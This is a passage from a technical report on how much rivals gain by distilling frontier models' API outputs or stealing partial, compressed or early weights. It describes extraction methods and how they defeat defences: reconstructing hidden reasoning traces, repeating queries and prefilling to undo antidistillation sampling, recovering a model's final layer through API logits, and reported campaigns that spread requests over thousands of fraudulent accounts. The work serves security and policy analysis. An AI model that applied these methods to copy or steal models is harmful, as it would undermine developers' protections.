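| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Reconstructed traces, R1-based helper | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Training on the unmodified summaries severely degraded both students. Lambert similarly observes that adding a teacher's outputs to a training pipeline can unexpectedly make a student worse, and that working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

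The last two rows matter more for valuing theft. With the R1-based helper, reconstructed traces beat GPT-5.4 mini's bare answers by wide margins, but R1's own traces did about as well for Qwen and better for Llama. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these tasks, so a rival that could use the open model had little reason to collect the closed model's outputs. With the weak helper, the commercial outputs improved Qwen's results by 10 to 12 points over training on the weak model's outputs alone. Outputs are therefore worth most when the teacher is well ahead of every open model at the skill the rival wants. Lambert similarly argues that Claude's skill as an agent made it an unusually valuable teacher in early 2026, though he expected that advantage to fade within months.

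The outputs are cheap. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. At that model's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 would cost about $18,000. A larger teacher would cost more, but still far less than a frontier training run. For a while, full traces were not much more expensive. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that recovering 10,000 hidden traces cost about $720, on top of any queries needed to produce them. Their method stopped working after they informed the providers.

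### Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

Lambert argues that large-scale reinforcement learning limits what a rival can gain by training on a stronger model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores attempts at a task, and the model being trained (the student) has to generate those attempts itself. A stronger model's solution may contain steps that the student would almost never take, and it does not show where the student goes wrong. Generating attempts also takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning. If Lambert is right, outputs can give the rival a better starting point, but the rival still needs the chips, environments and graders to run the reinforcement learning itself.

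DeepSeek's experiments show that a developer with a strong base model may not need example traces even as a starting point. It trained R1-Zero from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, without any example traces. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the 79.8% of R1, which started from a few thousand example traces and went through several further stages of training. However, R1-Zero was a less useful product, as it mixed languages and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions, against 83.3% for R1. Cutting such a developer off from other models' outputs would have done little to reduce its model's performance in mathematics.

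Smaller models depend more on a teacher model's outputs. When DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32B model without R1's samples, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. A rival that can afford to train only models of this size would therefore gain more from R1's outputs than from the reinforcement learning.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every model they tested when both methods used the same mathematics questions. DeepSeek had found the opposite. One likely reason for the disagreement is that most students in the 2026 paper could learn much less from their teacher than from R1. Their teacher was a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had itself been through reinforcement learning.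 DeepSeek also gave its students a very large, carefully selected set of examples.

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, which is the most relevant result for a rival. Javaheri and colleagues tested the combination only on models of up to 3 billion weights, but they also explain why it works. After distillation, a student could solve more of the problems at least once in many attempts, though it was less accurate on a single attempt than a student trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then made those rare successes more common.

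This effect could be large. If traces raise a student's success rate from 1% to 20%, then by the formula for useful tasks in the previous section, the share of tasks the student can learn from rises from about 8% to 83%. A good start can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for later training.

Outputs can help during reinforcement learning as well as before it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that a teacher can grade the student's own attempts. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested a version of this with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model as the student. For each problem, the teacher compared several of its own answers with the student's attempts and wrote a list of criteria, such as whether the solution factorises an expression correctly. It then marked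 each attempt against the list, and the student trained on the marks. The student's score on AIME rose from 24% to 65%.

They ran a similar experiment with an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which allowed them to compare grading with classical methods that use the teacher's probabilities.

| Method, with the open-weight teacher | Information used | AIME 2024 | Average of four competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
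| No training | None | 24.2% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | Text | 26.7% | 17.3% |
| Matching probabilities on the student's attempts | Probabilities | 47.9% | 32.8% |
| An improved version of the same | Probabilities | 50.7% | 35.3% |
| Grading the student's attempts | Text | 63.3% | 45.9% |

Fine-tuning on answers did little here, as in the earlier experiments, while grading worked better than both methods that used probabilities. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the grading scheme scored the correct one higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities favoured it only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Withholding probabilities may therefore protect a provider less than it seems to.

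Part of the gain may have come from an ability that Qwen3-4B already had and the training brought out, since the model has a reasoning mode that was off in these tests. On GPQA, which tests science questions, the student taught by GPT-5.2-chat improved only from 35.7% to 36.5%. The open-weight teacher also produced nearly as good a student as the commercial GPT-5.2-chat did, with an average of 45.9% on the four competitions against 49.3%.

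A teacher can also help during this stage by correcting the student's attempts in text, as in *EvoOPD* (2026). *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that a teacher's guidance can pass on knowledge that the student would not learn from scores alone. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the student also gained more when it learned from its own attempts. A second model learned to tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, and rewarded the student for making them harder to distinguish. The largest student's rating reached 52.1 with this method, compared with 50.6 from ordinary fine-tuning.

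Lambert's limit therefore applies to computing but only partly to information. The rival has to generate the attempts on its own chips, but a teacher can keep improving the training signal throughout the run if the rival has steady access to it. In Hong and colleagues' set-up, each problem needed four teacher answers, a list of criteria and marks for eight attempts. For 17,000 problems, this comes to about 220,000 responses if the teacher marks each attempt in a single response. Lambert considers live grading of this kind extremely unlikely in one reported campaign, because the rival had spread its access over so many accounts.

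Reinforcement learning can also make a student model better than its teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. An outsider would find it harder to surpass the teacher.

### How well defences hold up

Hiding traces looks effective against a rival that only fine-tunes a model on what it can see. But in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, reconstructing the traces recovers about half of the benefit of R1's full traces, and further training can close the rest of the gap. Javaheri and colleagues trained one copy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights on real traces and another on traces reconstructed from summaries. The second copy did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning the two were about equal on the harder mathematics tests. The result was similar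 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. If it also holds for large models, hiding traces mainly protects a developer against rivals that, unlike serious competitors, can't do their own reinforcement learning.

A rival also gains more by making more queries. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. With 5,000 queries, Qwen did worse on MATH500 than the 71.2% it had scored before training. A provider that could limit a rival to a few thousand queries might therefore prevent most of the gain in mathematics, at least with this method. But 15,000 queries would have cost only about $260, and a rival can spread them over several accounts.

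Each of those queries used a new question, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of queries from that of the number of different prompts. Libon and colleagues treat these as two separate limits, since a rival can send the same prompt many times. Queries are cheap, but prompts that draw out useful answers are expensive to produce at scale.

They used the distinction to retest antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from them. The defence also makes the teacher worse. In the original evaluation, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20% lowered the student's by about 40%. That evaluation assumed that a rival asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets.

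Libon and colleagues gave the rival 5,231 school mathematics problems and allowed it between one and four queries per problem on average. The defence often makes the teacher repeat itself, and deleting the repetitions recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries. With two queries per problem, the rival could replace many of the wrong answers, and the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings. The 40% loss shrank to a few percent. At stronger settings, the teacher makes more mistakes, so honest customers also have to repeat queries more often. A rival that queried only as often as those customers would need to could undo nearly all of the protection at these settings too.

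Some providers' APIs let customers fix the opening words of an answer. When the rival could do this, the student gained about five more percentage points, and with enough queries the defence had almost no effect at any of the five settings. Anthropic has removed the feature from its recent Claude models.

Libon and colleagues kept the number of problems fixed, so their results don't show how the defence would perform against a rival with very few or very many prompts. They also used easy problems and a small student model. A rival that wants to learn a skill for which good prompts are scarce might be limited more by its data budget than by its query budget.

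Reinforcement learning weakens this defence as well. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on outputs from the two milder versions were almost as good as one trained on unaltered outputs, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest version did lasting harm to the student, and it made the teacher useless to customers. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

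Another approach is to rewrite the traces after the teacher has finished reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this lowered the scores of students with 4 and 8 billion weights, while telling the teacher to write unhelpful traces left a student within 3% of its normal accuracy. But Libon and colleagues point out that the evaluation again assumed a rival that asks each question once and does not clean up the results. The evaluation also did not include reinforcement learning, so the protection could be as fragile as antidistillation sampling.

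These defences are all difficult because a customer who asks for a proof needs the steps, and a rival can learn from the same steps. Developers can avoid this trade-off in narrow areas where most customers do not need the answers. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering many cybersecurity questions and reportedly foiled one rival's attempt to collect training data on that subject. A developer could go further and reserve its best model for internal use or selected customers, but it would lose the revenue from selling it widely.

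Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in looking for patterns across many queries and accounts, because a single request from a rival can look just like one from a researcher. As far as they can tell from public reports, providers now detect such campaigns mostly after the fact. Nobody has published a test of how much capability a student model would lose if a provider cut off the rival's accounts partway through a campaign.

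## Experiments on partial weights and earlier checkpoints

A thief who takes weights has part of the model itself, unlike a rival that imitates the model by training on its outputs. But the thief may get only some of the layers, a degraded copy, or a version from before the developer finished training.

### Why half a weight file is not half a model

A thief who steals half a dataset can still train on it, but half a model is less useful because every layer of an ordinary language model takes part in producing every token. Each layer changes a list of numbers it receives from the one before and passes it on, until the last layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. A thief with only the first half of the layers gets numbers with no readable meaning, and one with only the second half has no suitable input for them.

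The thief can join up the remaining layers and skip the gaps, but the result depends on which layers are missing. In an experiment described in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the 30 layers of a small model one at a time and measured perplexity, which is roughly the model's uncertainty about the next token, expressed as a number of equally likely options. Removing any one of ten layers made little difference, while removing layer 11 multiplied perplexity by more than 600.

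Engineers who shrink models choose the layers they can best do without, but a thief has to take whatever is there. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing six chosen layers from a small Qwen model gave a perplexity of 625, while removing six at random gave an average of about 41,000. Results can also vary widely between random draws. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), removing four random layers from a Mistral model gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 across three draws.

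Damage builds up unevenly as more layers are removed. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that several models held up well as they lost later, more redundant layers, then failed abruptly when they began to lose early and middle ones. Some skills also fail before others. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing a single layer could sharply lower scores in mathematics and coding while summarisation stayed largely stable. Some of the pruned models could no longer do sums such as (7 + 5) − 6.

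A fragment's value is therefore not proportional to its size. *SLIP* (2024) proposes a defence based on this. The defence splits each weight matrix into components, keeps a small but essential part on a secure machine, and leaves most of the weights on a less secure one. If it works as intended, a thief could copy most of the weights and still have no useful model.

A small fragment can also be valuable if the thief already has the rest of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, mentions earlier work that recovered a model's private final layer when the layers beneath it were public, which would give a thief the whole model. The same would apply if a company fine-tuned only a few layers of an open-weight model.

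### Stealing one layer through an API

In 2024, researchers recovered a layer of several commercial language models without breaking into anything. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, targeted the last layer, which works as follows:

scores = W × hidden state

The hidden state is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model computes from the prompt. The last layer's weight matrix, W, turns those numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h is only a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. If an outsider collects complete lists of scores for many prompts, the number of linearly independent lists stops growing at h. For one open model, it stopped at 2,048, which is the model's true h.

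The same lists also reveal W, though only up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns. No API returned complete lists of scores, but some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens. With enough queries, an attacker could use these features to work out the remaining scores.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
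|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the widths were right. For the two GPT-3.5 models, the researchers found only the width and did not extract the layer.

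The attack gave a rival almost no capability. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, the last layer would be a 32,000 by 8,192 matrix, or about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the layers below are not simple multiplications.

The width is more useful to a competitor, since it tends to rise with a model's total size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) independently discovered the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA has that width, so a rival might have guessed that OpenAI's model was fairly small, though models of equal width can differ a lot in other ways. Finlayson and colleagues could also tell from the outputs when a provider had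 updated its model.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues suggested stopping customers from adjusting token scores and viewing probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly to hide the width. In November 2026, *From Models to Services* still used the 2024 attack as its example of exact extraction from a commercial model.

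### What a copy with missing layers is worth

A thief with enough computing power can retrain a damaged model. Research on pruning, which removes part of a model to make it smaller, gives some idea of how much the surviving weights help.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful comparison, in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model of 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They also trained models of the same reduced shape from scratch, on either 50 billion or 250 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science and logic.

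| What was left after pruning | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then retrained on 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| All the layers, made narrower | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Half of the individual weights, spread throughout | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

The first row is closest to a theft that misses some layers. Starting from the surviving layers added 3.7 points, while training from scratch for longer added 5.5. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, the pruned model did about as well as one trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens, so the fragment saved about two-thirds of the training a model of this size would have needed to match it.

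That advantage shrinks as more layers are removed. It was much smaller with eight or four of the 32 layers left, and had almost disappeared with two. It also shrinks the longer both models train, so the fragment is less useful to a rival that can afford a full training run than to one that can afford only a short run.

The copy in the last row kept every layer but lost half its individual weights, and it beat even the longer training run. Xu and colleagues conclude that the surviving weights carry knowledge that extra training tokens alone don't replace, but only if the missing weights are finely scattered.

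Other pruning studies report repairing models with much less training. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) needed 40 times fewer tokens than training each smaller model from scratch. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) cut Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original. But both papers trained the pruned models on the intact model's full output probabilities. Someone with a partial copy does not have the intact model and could at best buy its text through the API.

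These repairs also leave weaknesses that don't show in average scores. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the rest on answers the intact models had written. A Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. The researchers then trained the damaged models specifically on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

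| Model | Intact | A quarter of layers removed | After retraining on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | Not stated | 11.3% |

This was a small repair designed for someone with a single GPU, but a larger one may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues also tested the Llama model that had lost half its layers and been retrained on 94 billion tokens, and it kept only about half of the original's accuracy on the same problems. Retraining on more tokens also brings diminishing returns. *TraceNAS* (2026) cut a model from 6.7 billion weights to 2.7 billion. The smaller model's average score was 60.7% after 10 billion tokens, 62.8% after 20 billion and 63.1% after 50 billion, compared with 70.2% for the original.

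These figures may overstate what a thief could recover, because the researchers had the whole model when they chose what to remove. A thief with random gaps would probably start from something worse. The figures may also understate it, because the researchers wanted small models and so left the gaps empty. A thief with plenty of chips could put new layers in the gaps and train those, which might recover more of the original. The researchers didn't test this in any of these experiments.

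### Degraded copies of the whole model

A lossy copy has every layer but stores each weight less precisely. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually from 16 bits per weight to four or more. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work as it is. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress further, because the copy only has to be a good starting point for retraining. Afterwards, the thief can store the weights at full precision again.

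The researchers compressed two Qwen models to different degrees, then retrained the smaller one on 1 billion tokens and the larger one on only 50 million. For comparison, they gave models with random weights the same training.

| Copy | Bits per weight | MMLU | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5% | 3.28 |
| Compressed and retrained | 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.15 | 54.9% | 3.69 |
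| Compressed and retrained | 0.58 | 48.4% | 4.27 |
| Random weights, same training | – | 25.6% | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5% | 2.55 |
| Compressed and retrained | 3.01 | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| Compressed and retrained | 2.26 | 61.2% | 3.16 |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.5 | 48.5% | 3.22 |
| Random weights, same training | – | 27.4% | 6.0 |

Compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks its file to a fourteenth of its original size and lowers its MMLU score by only 1.6 points. The models with random weights scored about the same as guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed copy, not from the retraining. A model compressed to the same size with a standard method, meant for running the compressed model directly, scored 23.5%.

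The repair is cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model of this size on 1 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs about $20 at the prices and utilisation used earlier. By the same method, training the original on 7 trillion tokens would cost about $140,000. If the same ratio held for a frontier run costing $390 million, Epoch AI's middle estimate for GPT-4.5, the repair would cost about $56,000. Nobody has tested this near that scale, but even if the repair cost a hundred times more, the thief would still avoid most of the cost of the run.

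MMLU probably makes the copies look better than they are. The rise in loss from 3.28 to 3.69 corresponds to training with about a tenth of the compute, by the rough conversion used earlier for hyperparameters. Part of that rise may come from the instruction tuning at the end of the repair, which moves a model away from ordinary web text. Still, Shrestha and colleagues' pruned models recovered best on multiple-choice tests like MMLU. Brown and colleagues did not test whether their copies could still write a proof or a working program.

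The larger model did worse at similar levels of compression, perhaps because it was repaired with a twentieth as many tokens. Brown and colleagues suggest that large models may be easier to compress, and that Llama 3 70B could shrink 160-fold. They based that figure only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and didn't retrain the 70B model or test what it could do.

A degraded copy is therefore worth far more than a copy of the same size that is missing whole layers, if the thief can retrain it. Brown and colleagues assume that stealing part of a model is much less valuable than stealing all of it. The pruning results support that assumption for missing layers, but not for small losses scattered through the whole file.

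### What a stolen base model leaves to do

An earlier checkpoint is complete and runs without repair, but it lacks the training that came after it. How much that matters depends on how much the remaining training costs and how much it improves the model.

The best public cost figures are for Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours for each stage. The first row of the table covers pretraining and an initial round of fine-tuning, because the two finished models share that round. The dollar amounts assume $2 per GPU-hour.

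| Olmo 3 32B, final runs only | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base, including first fine-tuning | 1,120,912 | $2.2 million |
| Further post-training, ordinary assistant | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| Further post-training, reasoning model | 96,561 | $193,000 |

Someone who stole the shared base and the exact recipe for finishing it could have produced the reasoning model with 8% of the compute used in its final runs. Without the recipe, the thief would have had to find one, and more than 91% of the GPU-hours in each post-training stage went to experiments and failed runs. If that share was 91–93% for the reasoning model, its post-training took about 1.1 to 1.4 million GPU-hours in all, as much as the final pretraining run. The team also used about 4.9 million hours on older AMD chips to generate and filter training data, most of it for post-training. A thief would therefore gain more from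 either the base model or the post-training recipe if they also had the other.

A thief who stole a base model would have more training left to do if the developer relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates how best to divide a fixed computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for the latter rose from about 20% for models of 50 million weights to 28% for models of 680 million. The models are tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate to get the trend. But even if frontier developers devote 28% of their final training computation to reinforcement learning, a thief with a base model still skips nearly three-quarters of that computation.

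The base model is further behind the final model in capability than these costs suggest. About four-fifths of R1-Zero's AIME score came from reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, reinforcement learning added 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning, compared with the previous training stage.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can bring new problems within a model's reach, at least in coding. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, further on code and then put it through large-scale reinforcement learning. The model's average score rose, and so did its score when it needed only one success in several attempts. The base model therefore seems to have had less to offer than the finished one. If reinforcement learning had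 only made the model more likely to find answers it could already reach, someone with the base model could have gotten many of the same answers by sampling more attempts.

Cursor's project also shows that a company can turn weights pretrained by someone else into a competitive product. Cursor reported results on public coding tests comparable to those of the best systems at the time.

### Late and early checkpoints

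A checkpoint from near the end of post-training lacks only the last improvements, and a capable thief can replace those. The coding company Cognition tested something similar when it built SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained extensively with reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition reports the scores in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2, built on K3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
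|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

Extra training added 4.5 to 5.8 points to a model that was already finished. If an outsider can add that much, a thief with similar skills loses little by stealing a checkpoint that lacks the last few points from the developer's own post-training. Stealing that checkpoint is close to stealing the final weights, and it may happen weeks before the final weights exist.

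On Terminal-Bench 4, in the last row, Cognition's training of another developer's model, K3, closed only about a sixth of the gap between K3 and Fable 5.1. A thief who took a late checkpoint of Fable 5.1 would presumably have started with most of that lead. Cognition trained mainly for coding and created the FrontierCode test, so the results may not carry over to other skills.

Stealing an early checkpoint mainly saves a rival money, because a rival equipped to finish the training run could have started its own. Pretraining Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours, so a checkpoint stolen halfway through would have saved the thief about 525,000 GPU-hours. That is worth about $1 million, or three weeks on the team's cluster.

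An early checkpoint isn't much use as it stands, either. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a halfway checkpoint's loss may be only 3–4% higher than the finished base model's. But frontier training compute grows so fast that a leading developer would have used half as much about five months earlier, and the best free models are only about four months behind the frontier and come with post-training. Someone who wants a model to use today would probably do better to download a free one, unless the developer is well ahead of its published models.

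### What weights reveal about the training data

Weights show a model's architecture directly, including its depth, its width and how its parts connect. They also contain traces of the documents that the developer trained on, though not a list of them.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to recover fine-tuning data from the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, and the difference between the two checkpoints is roughly the sum of those pushes. The researchers took a large collection of unrelated public text, used the fine-tuned model to label it, and calculated how each passage would push the original weights. They then picked passages one at a time so that the combined push pointed from the first checkpoint towards the second.

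A fresh model was trained on the chosen passages to test their quality. The first three rows of the table show its accuracy on text-classification tasks after training on 1,000 passages chosen from Wikipedia.

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
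| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web documents, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The chosen passages closed between a third and two-thirds of the accuracy gap between random text and the real data. On the web documents, they closed more than three-quarters of the gap in perplexity.

The chosen text is a substitute for the stolen data, not a copy. In the web-document test, it was hardly more similar to the real training set than random text was, by the researchers' measure. A rival could use it to train a model in roughly the same direction, but would not get the developer's private documents or its experts' worked solutions. The models tested had at most 3 billion weights, and each had learned from only 10,000 examples. A frontier model's post-training draws on far more, and much of it is reinforcement learning, which provides no fixed set of texts for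 the method to recover.

The proportions of the data mix may be easier to recover than its contents. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also compared a model before and after fine-tuning. They blended the two sets of weights in different proportions to imitate the checkpoints saved during training, then used these artificial checkpoints to estimate how much of the data came from each source. The average error per source was as little as 4.6 percentage points for BERT, a small language model, and 10.4 for GPT-2. An error of ten points could easily mislead a rival about a minor source. The artificial checkpoints worked better than the real ones, so a thief who already had the weights from before and after fine-tuning might gain little for this purpose by stealing the checkpoints in between.

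A thief who already has the final model would find the reconstructed data useful only for training the next one, which may have a different architecture or start from the thief's own base. Both methods also need the weights from before fine-tuning. Anyone can download those weights if the model was built on a public base, but a developer that trains its own base can store it separately from the final weights, so a thief who takes only one can't compare the two.

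## Observed campaigns to collect outputs through APIs

Researchers who test distillation often work with about 10,000 answers. Since February 2026, US developers have reported that Chinese companies collected millions of answers from their models. These reports show which skills rivals think are worth copying and how they try to copy them. They contain much less evidence of how much the copying improved anyone's model.

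### The first disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) to three companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

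| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and answers to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, and using and coordinating tools |

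Most of the traffic targeted Claude's skills as an agent, where it was ahead of other models at the time. This fits the experimental finding that outputs are most valuable when the teacher has a clear lead. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This also fits the finding, because MiniMax would have had little reason to hurry if it had only needed a competent source of training text.

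DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is similar to the reconstructed traces that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its account did not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution themselves.

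OpenAI and Google gave fewer numbers. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking hidden reasoning traces around the time of R1's release. In February 2026 it told US lawmakers that Chinese companies were making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its models and those of other US laboratories (The Express Tribune, 2026). *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman) reports that OpenAI described attempts to recreate the whole training process, not just copy answers. Google described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract reasoning traces, but did not say who ran it.

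### How much text the companies collected

Writing in Interconnects on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, Nathan Lambert converted the exchanges into tokens by assuming that each one contained 10,000 to 25,000:

tokens collected = exchanges × tokens per exchange

At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumes, sixteen million exchanges would contain 160 to 400 billion tokens. He gives the range as roughly 150 to 400 billion. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times that size would be very reasonable. The table applies his assumption to each campaign separately.

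| Campaign | Tokens collected | Compared with the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.08–0.19 times |
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 times |
| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 times |
| The campaign Google described | 1–2.5 billion | 0.05–0.13 times |

Lambert concluded that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough outputs to meaningfully improve their post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 samples would have a negligible effect on its next model, V4. He considered DeepSeek's effort barely a serious experiment, probably run by a small team that most of the company knew nothing about.

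The number of tokens alone does not settle whether the effect was negligible. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the whole fine-tuning set for R1 had 6.4 billion tokens. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek took between a quarter and three-fifths of that amount from Claude. But some of those tokens were grades and reworded political answers, and DeepSeek could already produce reasoning traces in bulk with R1. The better argument for a negligible effect is therefore that DeepSeek needed Claude's outputs less than a weaker developer would.

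Lambert also doubts that anyone could easily measure the overall benefit in months. The gains are very uneven. A company with no training process of its own for a skill can improve quickly by copying the leader, but much other use of a stronger model is routine data cleaning that several models can do. Adding a teacher model's outputs to the training data can also make the student model worse. Anthropic could count only the use of its own model, so nobody outside the three companies knows how much they took from other models.

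### The campaigns after February

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June 2026 it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap. Traffic may have grown, Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba, or both, so a count made during a campaign may be far too low.

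The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
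| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
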